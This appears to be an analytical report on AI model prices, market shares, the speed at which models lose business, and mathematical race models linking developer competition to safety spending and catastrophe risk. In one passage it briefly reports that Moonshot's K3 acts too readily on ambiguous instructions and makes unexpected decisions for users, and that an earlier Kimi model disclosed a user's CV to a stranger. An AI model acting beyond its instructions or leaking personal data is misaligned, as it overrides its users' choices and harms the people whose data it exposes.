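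People who say that AI is getting cheaper usually mean the price of a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures this by finding the cheapest model at each date that can match an older model's benchmark score. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored higher than GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost $0.12 per million tokens. Epoch fitted a trend to such data and found that the price of matching GPT-4 on those questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across six benchmarks and various levels of performance, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

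Those data end in early 2025, and Epoch has since become more cautious about them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that the series ignores reasoning models, which write much more text per answer, and may favor small models that do better on benchmarks than in real work. It puts the decline at very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. For example, scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December. The price per token was higher in December, so the total cost fell by less than the token count, to a third of the April figure.

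Prices fall more slowly within a class of product than at a fixed level of quality. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. A customer who moves to the new economy model each year gets a better model as well as a lower price. Epoch holds quality fixed, so it counts the whole gain as a fall in price.

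The price of the newest flagship follows no steady downward path. Tunguz (2026), in *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, a venture investor's analysis, shows OpenAI's flagship price falling and then rising again, and Google's rising too. OpenAI's prices per million tokens illustrate the problem of choosing a starting point:

| Model | When at this price | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | late 2024 | $2.50 | $10 |
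| o1-preview | January 2025 | $15 | $60 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

The price rose a lot if the comparison starts with GPT-4o, but fell if it starts with o1-preview. The increase from Sol to Astra is clearer, since OpenAI put its new best model in a more expensive class. Anthropic did the same when it launched Fable 5 at twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8.

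OpenAI argues in its launch announcement that GPT-6 Astra is better value because it finishes a task with fewer tokens and retries. Token use matters when comparing companies. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks model prices, reports that Artificial Analysis spent $5,324 running its tests on Astra and $13,129 on Claude Fable 5.1, although the two cost the same per token.

### The price cuts of 2026

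By June 2026 OpenAI was considering large price cuts because it expected Anthropic to cut its prices, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026). On 30 July, two weeks after K3's release, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80 percent and the price of the mid-tier Terra by 20 percent. It left the price of Sol, then its best model, unchanged.

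OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the price cut to years of efficiency gains. The most recent include a 20 percent reduction in the cost of serving a model and a more than 15 percent improvement in token-generation efficiency. Even if both gains applied fully to Luna, they would lower its cost by about 30 percent. Earlier gains may account for the rest of the price cut, or OpenAI may have accepted a thinner margin. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese models and notes that the cut came only three weeks after launch, when developers usually wait months. DeepSeek, for example, charged about 28 cents for output that cost $25 on Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026).

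Anthropic responded within two weeks. The Stack reports that it cancelled a planned September increase in the price of Claude Sonnet 5, from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15, without giving a reason. It had also launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. On 21 August OpenAI lowered the price of Sol to $4 and $20. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this as a promotional price lasting until at least 21 November. Sol's successor, GPT-6 Sol, costs $2 and $10, the price Moonshot later chose for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a flagship model priced 20 percent below its predecessor.

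Some providers raised their prices or scheduled increases. Willison notes that Google scheduled the price of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December, from $2 and $10. B360 (2026) reports that in August some of China's best-known AI companies were raising their fees as demand for their open models grew.

### How buyers respond to a lower price

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted the price of each model on OpenRouter against its use and found an almost flat trendline. A 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. They describe demand as relatively insensitive to price and conclude that models are not yet a commodity.

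However, the trendline compares different models, and expensive models tend to be better, so it does not imply that raising a model's price would attract more customers. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B Instruct, a small open-weight model, and had roughly 9,000 times the use.

A little algebra shows how far off the trendline could be. Suppose a model's use *Q* depends on its price *P* and its quality *A*:

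ln *Q* = *a* − *e* ln *P* + *g* ln *A*

Here *e* is the figure a seller wants to know, the percentage by which use rises when the price of a given model falls by 1 percent, and *g* measures how strongly buyers respond to quality. If quality is on average *d* percent higher for every 1 percent of extra price, a trendline drawn across models has the slope

−*e* + *g* × *d*

Aubakirova and colleagues found a slope of about −0.06. That slope could come either from buyers who hardly care about price (*e* = 0.06 and *d* = 0) or from buyers who care a great deal about both price and quality (*e* = 1.5 and *g* × *d* = 1.44). In the second case, a 10 percent price cut would raise a model's use by about 17 percent.

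Measuring how buyers respond to a price cut would require tracking use of the same model before and after the cut, and accounting for what rivals did in the meantime. Ramp's figures for October, when use rose as token prices fell, suggest that buyers do care about price, but they too show only a correlation.

### Whether models are becoming commodities

Roytburg's figures show that Anthropic charged American businesses about 90 cents per million tokens in September, while OpenAI charged 48 cents, a gap of nearly two to one that had lasted all year. Roytburg writes that tokens are starting to sell like salt or wheat, but a wheat farmer could not sustain such a gap. Some of it may exist because Anthropic's customers choose more expensive models, and Ramp's economist thinks Anthropic's advantage is shrinking.

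Taboga argues that customers mostly buy a service in which the model is one component. A coding agent such as Claude Code also needs software that assembles the prompts, calls the model repeatedly, runs the code and deals with failures. A rival doesn't get this software when a developer publishes a model's weights. But selling the model and tools together protects whoever owns the tools, who isn't necessarily the model's developer. Tunguz recounts that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its own production model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

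A shortage of computing power is another obstacle for newcomers. Within days of K3's launch, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them. Other companies can host an open-weight model, but one with 2.8 trillion parameters needs a lot of expensive hardware, so large cloud providers have an advantage whichever model customers choose.

Contracts matter most to banks, hospitals, law firms and governments. These buyers want guarantees about where their data goes and a supplier they can hold liable, and Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence services. An American host could remove much of these concerns by running K3 on its own servers and signing the contract itself. The host would still have to check the model for hidden risks, and buyers have good reason to pay for protection against model failures. Moonshot acknowledges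 that K3 can act too readily on ambiguous instructions and make unexpected decisions for the user, and an earlier Kimi model disclosed one user's CV to a stranger.

Some customers switch anyway. Lindy, a start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and said this saved millions of dollars. Tunguz also cites a test by Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. After further training, Kimi 2.6 passed 15 of 100 legal tasks at a cost of $84, while Anthropic's Opus passed 14 at a cost of $954. A difference of one task is too small to show which model is better, but the elevenfold difference in cost is large. An investor chose these success stories, and companies whose switch went badly are less likely to publicize it.

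The commodity claim is most convincing for small models doing routine work. Willison reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all charge $0.10 and $0.50 for their cheapest models on shorter prompts, an eightieth of the price of Fable 5.2. Tools that send each request to the cheapest adequate model add to the pressure on prices, according to OODA Loop's *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of business queries (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

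How long a frontier developer can keep charging more depends partly on how easily rivals can copy its model by training on its answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of collecting some 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3. Taboga doubts that copying works well for long tasks. If a copy has a 1 percent chance of departing from the original at each step, it has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of departing at least once in 100 steps, and it has not learned how to recover. A copy can still do well on short benchmark questions, and many buyers and investors look at benchmark scores.

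### Thin margins and safety budgets

Taboga warns that profit margins could fall for developers who depend mainly on selling access to models, but does not discuss safety. The claim that thin margins would reduce safety budgets is an inference, as is the rest of the argument here.

Suppose a developer sells $100 million of tokens and spends $60 million on the computing power to serve them, leaving $40 million for research, safety work and everything else. If it cuts prices by 20 percent and sells the same number of tokens, it has $20 million left. To get back to $40 million, it must sell twice as many tokens or make each one a third cheaper to serve. These proportions are plausible. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 60 percent of its revenue, although that spending also covers research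 and training.

Managers would not necessarily take the missing money from safety. The largest developers can easily afford testing, and cheaper computing also makes large automated tests cheaper to run. The squeeze is more worrying at small developers of open-weight models. They have less money, other companies can earn the fees for hosting their models, and they can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. (Open publication may also reduce the pressure to race: in one mathematical model, it slows the race under ideal conditions.)

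Falling prices probably threaten the largest developers' time for testing more than their budget for it. Suppose a developer can charge a high price for a new flagship model until a rival matches it on a fixed date. Delaying the launch by a month for testing loses a sixth of the high-priced sales if that date is six months away, and a third if it is three months away. Within days of K3's launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on Artificial Analysis's index. Some commentators suspect that American developers keep finished models in reserve for such moments. If so, a quick response need not mean rushed testing, but no public evidence confirms this.

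## Market shares and changes of leader from 2023 to 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other company had a model close to it. By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all near the frontier, and first place could change within days. Business spending is more concentrated, with most of it now going to two companies.

### From one leader to several

The first draft of *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), from September 2023, described a market in which GPT-4 had a large technical lead and OpenAI had most of the sales. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra instead found "fierce competition". Sixteen developers had produced models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard.

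That leaderboard asks people which of two models answered their request better, and turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is Δ points higher than another's, its chance of winning a comparison is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, so users would prefer its answer about 55 percent of the time. They would prefer it to the answer from Anthropic's model, in fourth place, 58 percent of the time, and to the original GPT-4's about 71 percent of the time. A customer with everyday requests therefore had little reason to pay extra for the top model, though votes on such requests can hide differences on harder work such as programming.

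Korinek and Vipra also noticed that OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after losing first place, for example after Google overtook it in August 2024. The timing suggests that a rival's launch can lead a company to release an update sooner, although OpenAI was updating its models every few months anyway. OpenAI remained well ahead in users and revenue.

### Two measures of concentration that disagree

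Du estimates that the HHI for inference (running a trained model to answer customers' requests) fell by more than half in three years. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of firms a market with that HHI would have if they were all the same size.

| Quarter | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Q1 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| Q3 2024 | 2,650 | 3.8 |
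| Q1 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| Q1 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

Over the same period, OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, and the combined share of the four largest firms fell from about 95 to 81 percent. DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13 percent within 18 months. Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, using a threshold of 2,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but it is still highly concentrated by the Justice Department's threshold of 1,800.

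Du had no data on sales volumes and estimated the shares from proxies that the paper doesn't describe, so the direction of the change is more believable than the exact figures. The estimates also leave out chips and cloud computing, and they are weak evidence about chatbot subscriptions, which customers don't buy by the token.

Business spending, by contrast, has recently become more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's annual report, estimates what enterprises spend on access to models through APIs, which let a company's own software call a model. Anthropic's share rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year and OpenAI's from 27 to 31 percent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. Squaring and adding those shares gives an HHI of at least 4,067, up from between 2,770 and 2,914 a year earlier. That is not far below Du's figure for early 2023, when OpenAI held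 the lead that Anthropic holds now.

Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between use and revenue. According to a Chinese newspaper's account of the Menlo report (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*), open-weight models accounted for 19 percent of the tokens that American enterprises used in September 2026, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent, because their tokens cost $0.13 per million on average, against $0.70 for closed models. DeepSeek could hardly have 13 percent of the market by revenue when all open-weight models together account for 4 percent of spending. Chinese models account for 89 percent of the spending on open-weight models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone accounts for 61 percent.

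Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its survey covered fewer than 400 American decision-makers, so its figures need checking. Ramp's payment records also put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic took the lead among Ramp's customers in May, by 41 to 39 percent, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), and it was still ahead in October. The gap is much narrower than Menlo's, but Ramp counts paying firms regardless of how much each one spends.

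| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of enterprise API spending, September 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Ramp customers that pay the company, October 2026 (Kharazian) | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given |
| Enterprises' main platform for AI agents, August 2026 (VentureBeat survey) | 11% | 33% | 24% |

The last row, from *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), reverses the ranking in the rows above. The 162 companies surveyed named the software they mainly use to coordinate agents, but a company can buy that software from one supplier and run another supplier's model with it. The sample is also small, with Anthropic's 11 percent representing 18 companies.

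Among consumers, the user counts of ChatGPT and the Gemini app put OpenAI and Google ahead, but those counts don't convert into market shares.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 beat it 16 days later. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160 in June 2026, which gave Anthropic its first lead in two years. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took first place. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, by 23 October it shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the frontier than any Gemini model since February.

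On 9 November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, five points above the previous best according to Epoch's newsletter. That is about four months of progress at the usual rate. By 17 November GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names the two models together as the top of the index. OpenAI can't have trained a new model in eight days, so it must have had this one nearly finished. The lead was therefore in models on sale, and the two companies' research may have been about level throughout.

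Many smaller leads may be noise. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro ran from 142.6 to 147.3, a width of 4.7 points, while the gap in June 2026 was one point. The leader also depends on the task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a record mathematics score for Astra, but a software engineering score of 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra's successor came first overall on a set of 206 professional tasks but had the same weakness in software engineering. Engineering teams account for most of the AI spending that Ramp can classify, so a lead in coding is probably worth more than a lead in the overall index.

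Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The lag may differ in other fields. If it holds in cybersecurity, a developer that puts safeguards around a new hacking capability has about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar capability but without the safeguards.

### How fast a model loses its place

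*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly individual models lose business. It reconstructs weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026 and tracks each model's share of revenue from its fourth week on sale. Among models that ranked in the top tenth for capability at launch, the median model lost half its share within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20, and 96 percent within a year.

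It is harder to establish that rivals caused the loss. Rival models of similar or greater capability come out more than once every two weeks, so there are few four-week periods without such a release to use for comparison. An established model's share fell by about 23 percent in the four weeks after a release, but also by about 21 percent in the periods without one.

Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at which products gained the lost share. They assumed that a model's own appeal stays constant once it is at least 26 weeks old, provided its price doesn't change. If such a model loses share, the alternatives must have improved, so they divided the loss among the products that gained. By this method, newer models from other companies took 84 percent of the share that frontier models lost in their first year. The developer's own newer models took 14 percent, or about a third if customers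 tend to stay with the same developer, and price cuts explained almost none of the loss. The result depends on the assumption about old models. If the age threshold is a year instead of 26 weeks, the portion taken by other companies' newer models falls to 53 percent.

A model can lose market share and still earn nearly as much as before if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 percent less than at the start. If OpenRouter's revenue had grown only as fast as that of the largest developers, the median model's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

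These findings give a developer a reason to release early, which a small calculation can illustrate. Suppose that rivals improve at the same pace whether or not the developer launches, and that customers adopt a new model at once. If the model's share shrinks at a rate *δ* per week and the market's revenue grows at a rate *g*, a delay of *d* weeks costs this fraction of everything the model would have earned:

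1 − e^(−(*δ* − *g*) × *d*)

Zhang and colleagues put *δ* at 0.07. A four-week delay would then cost about 24 percent of the model's lifetime revenue in a market that isn't growing, and about 18 percent in one that triples every year. The company as a whole would lose less, because it would still earn revenue from its older models.

How quickly a frontier model loses share depends on the kind of work. Its share of use halves in nine weeks in programming and in about seven months in role-play, while translation showed no measured decline. Customers with long contracts and tested integrations would also switch models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

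The paper's model of release timing gives a different result. In it, a developer saves up improvements until they justify the fixed cost of a release, which includes evaluation and safety work, so more expensive safety work leads to fewer, larger releases. But the model leaves out the two things that matter most for the worry about rushed testing, since the developer can't choose how much to test and its rivals' products stay the same while it waits.

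Zhang and colleagues also conclude that developers invest too little in better models, because the benefit to customers from a more capable model exceeds the profit it takes from rivals. In their simplest case, the profit taken from rivals equals 74 percent of the benefit that customers get without paying for it. The calculation includes only developers' profits, customers' gains and computing costs, not harm to other people, so it can't show whether developers release models too soon.

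### Why customers use several models

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, examined three launches on OpenRouter in early 2025 and found that rivals lost much less usage. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, but use of DeepSeek's models, GPT-4o and Llama showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users quickly without a visible drop in the use of other models.

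Both studies can be right because Fradkin counted tokens, while Zhang and colleagues measured shares. A new model that attracts new work lowers every older model's share even if no customer leaves, so some of the lost share probably reflects new work that went to rivals. Some of it was real replacement, though, since frontier models also lost more than 5 percent of their share each week within individual applications.

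Fradkin also found heavy multihoming. The study looked at four popular applications, two for coding and two for chatting with characters, and each used a mix of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model in the coding applications, although Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much for input and scored 73 percent on a coding benchmark, compared with Claude's 60 percent. Google was limiting how much developers could use Gemini 2.5 Pro at the time, which may explain part of Claude's lead. Programmers may also have valued qualities that the benchmark didn't measure, or used tools built around Claude.

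Many businesses also buy from more than one developer. In October, 56.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid an AI provider, so at least 28.6 percent paid both Anthropic and OpenAI (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), or at least half of those that paid any provider.

When customers use models from several developers (multihoming), a developer loses less by coming second, because customers can still give it the work it does best. They can also easily move work to a better model as soon as one appears. On OpenRouter, a new frontier model typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of its arrival. In coding, where buyers respond most strongly to capability, this ease of switching probably matters more than the smaller loss from coming second.

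### Chips, cloud computing and the developers' backers

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight in about three years, and a developer usually keeps such a position for only a few months. The markets that supply these developers are much more concentrated. In 2023, Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, which implies an HHI of at least 8,100. Three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market, which implies an HHI above 1,800 even if they were equal in size. These shares are three years old, but spending since then has favoured companies that were already large. The five biggest American technology firms invested $400 billion in 2025 and are forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026.

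Cloud companies also own or finance some of the developers. Google develops its own models, and Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra. The OECD worries that companies active in several layers can favour their own products, bundle AI with software that customers already use, and make it harder for customers to switch. Falling model prices would not prevent this. A developer that depends on a competitor for computing power can lose its independence even if it keeps all its customers.

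In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to selected companies because of the model's hacking ability. The OECD sees a competition problem in this safety measure because a developer's early partners can gain an undue advantage.

### Few firms or many

The cost of training favours a small number of firms. Zhang and colleagues put a frontier training run at $100 million to $1 billion. They calculate that, at a 60 percent margin, a model must reach annualised revenue of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch to repay its own training. Few companies have enough customers for that. Developers do reuse data, methods and trained systems in later models, so one failed launch need not ruin them, but this helps established developers more than newcomers. A company can also spread the cost of a trained model over any number of customers, and one with a popular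 search engine or office suite can offer the model to its existing users cheaply.

Even so, newcomers keep reaching the frontier. xAI had a model in third place on Korinek and Vipra's leaderboard within 17 months of its founding, and DeepSeek and Moonshot came close to the leaders with far less money. Open-weight models let other companies build on a trained model instead of training one from scratch. Distribution hasn't been decisive either. Google's share of enterprise API spending fell by more than half in a year, despite its own chips, cloud and billions of users.

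Well-funded developers can evidently build models near the frontier, but winning customers who pay well is harder. Of the eight developers on the OECD's list of quality and price leaders, only two have a large share of enterprise API spending. The forces towards concentration therefore seem stronger in revenue than in technology. Economists disagree about whether additional rivals make a race more dangerous, but in this market even the two leaders can't count on a month without pressure from rivals while they finish their tests.

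## Mathematical models of competing AI developers

Several researchers have built mathematical models of AI races to find out whether rivalry makes developers less careful and how much the number of rivals matters. In most of these models, more rivals mean more danger, but in one, competition raises spending on safety. The models differ mainly in what a firm has to do to beat its rivals and in who bears the losses when something goes wrong.

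### A race that only one team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team. The smaller μ is, the less capability determines the winner and the more a team can gain by lowering its safety level.

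A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But it already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and that victory is now riskier, which costs it ε ÷ *n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

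*s* × *e* ÷ μ = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

(If the answer is above 1, every team takes full precautions.) This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Adding teams lowers *s* because each team is then less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

The other two cases are teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

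| Number of teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because teams can tell when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions, since it has little chance of winning otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A very capable team therefore still takes big risks if its nearest rival is close behind. On public benchmarks in late 2026, the leading developers were at most a few points apart, which would be dangerous in this model, but nobody knows how to convert benchmark points into the model's units.

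More teams can also reduce the danger, if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

In this mathematical model, the race happens once and only the winner's safety level matters. In the real market, companies release new AI models every few months, and the second-best one can cause harm too. The teams in the race also choose their safety levels without being able to respond to one another. Real people may not find the equilibrium, which is one reason to run experiments.

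### The hazard that a month of delay saves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast developers race through a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. Finishing early improves a developer's odds of commercial leadership, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's business.

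Delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. But a slower developer also spends more months running each dangerous model. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, delay would only prolong exposure to the danger, and developers wouldn't slow down even under a rule that bound them all.

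Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, *H*, which adds up the risk over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to a hazard of 1.39. Developers' decisions depend on *V*, the amount by which *H* falls if all of them take one more month. If *V* is 8.3 percent a month, an extra month lowers *H* by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

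Suppose first that a common rule sets the same research share for every developer, so as to maximise their joint profit. The prize goes to one of them however fast they all move, so the only cost of delay is getting paid later. The developers accept another month if

*V* ≥ *r*

where *r* is the discount rate, the percentage by which a payoff loses value when it arrives a month later. Gan uses 3 percent a year, or 0.25 percent a month.

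A developer that is racing accepts the month only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of developers, three in the main case, and κ measures how much finishing early helps a developer win the lead. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by exp(κ). Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Against two rivals who are level with each other, that lead gives a developer a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. π is the share of the industry's eventual value that goes only to the winner. At π = 0.5, half of the value goes to the winner as a prize, and the developers share the other half equally.

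For three developers, the right-hand side is

3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

or about 8.3 percent a month. A racing developer therefore refuses any delay that saves less hazard than this, and its hurdle is 33 times as high as the hurdle under the common rule.

A developer that finishes a month earlier gains 0.25 percent from being paid sooner. Its chance of winning also rises by about 1.7 percentage points. At π = 0.5 the prize is worth three times the rest of its business, so the better odds add 2.5 percent of everything it expects to own, for a total gain of 2.75 percent. If it alone takes the extra month, the hazard falls by only a third of *V*, because the other two developers carry on as before. The delay also protects those two, but the developer ignores that benefit. It therefore waits only if a third of *V* is at least 2.75 percent, which means *V* must be at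 least 8.25 percent, the same threshold as in the formula.

With this hurdle, the three developers put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they nearly stop capability research, giving it 0.06 percent of their computing power. They then finish in 69 months and face a 6 percent probability of catastrophe. If the rule can delay the finish by at most a year, the probability falls only to 47 percent.

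The share of the extra danger attributed to the prize for speed depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction under the common rule. If each developer first counts all of the hazard that its research adds, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the prize afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The two causes reinforce each other, because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a reduction in hazard to justify the same private loss.

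### Market structure and the hurdle

Gan's formula connects the market described so far to safety. Halve the prize share to π = 0.25, and the hurdle for three developers falls to

0.75% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.75% + 3.75% = 4.5%

Developers then put 8.4 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 49 percent instead of 75 percent. A small prize share means that the runners-up also do well, for example because customers buy from several developers at once. Halving κ has the same effect as halving π, since the formula depends only on their product. A low κ means that coming first doesn't determine who leads, for example because customers can easily move to a later model.

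The developers in Gan's model compete once for lasting leadership, which is harder to secure by arriving first when customers can switch easily. But easy switching also makes developers lose more business for each month they offer an outdated model, as in the OpenRouter sales data, where new models took business within weeks. Gan's model includes only the first effect, so its results don't conflict with those data, and they don't show that multihoming and low switching costs are good for safety overall.

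Gan also varies the number of developers and the importance of an early finish:

| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three developers, contest half as decisive | 4.5 | 8% | 29 | 49% |
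| Two developers | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three developers | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four developers | 10.6 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Moving from two developers to three raises the share of computing power used for research nearly fivefold but saves only ten months. This is partly because quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace of progress at a given capability. A slower developer also has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages, because its stock doubles every six months.

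The hurdle rises steeply from two to four developers because Gan assumes that the total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many developers there are, so each newcomer reduces the part that any one developer can prevent by slowing down. Gan also reports an alternative in which every developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. The hurdle is then 7.5 percent for two developers, 8.25 for three and 8.0 for four, so each developer races about equally hard in all three markets. The total danger still rises with the number of developers in the cases Gan calculated, because more projects can go wrong. Fewer developers are safer in both versions, but only the first supports the common claim that an extra rival makes everyone else more reckless.

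### One developer's restraint and shared findings

In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone slightly reduces the probability of catastrophe, although developers often argue that doing so is pointless because their rivals would carry on. If one of three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

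When one of three developers is practically out of the contest, the other two slow down because they have more to lose. Each has nearly an even chance of winning the prize, so another month of lead adds less to what it already expects to win. With a smaller prize or more developers, one developer's restraint can instead make its rivals speed up.

Requiring safety research has a similar weakness. If every developer must put 25 percent of its computing power into safety research, the racers raise their capability research to 75 percent, the most the rule allows. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 54 percent, but the faster race offsets part of the benefit. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge that six companies signed in September 2026.

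If every developer published its research findings immediately, the race would slow as much as under the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so working faster would no longer improve a developer's chance of winning the prize. Each developer's research would also advance all the others, so a developer could no longer treat most of the industry's hazard as caused by others. The condition for accepting delay would again be *V* ≥ *r*.

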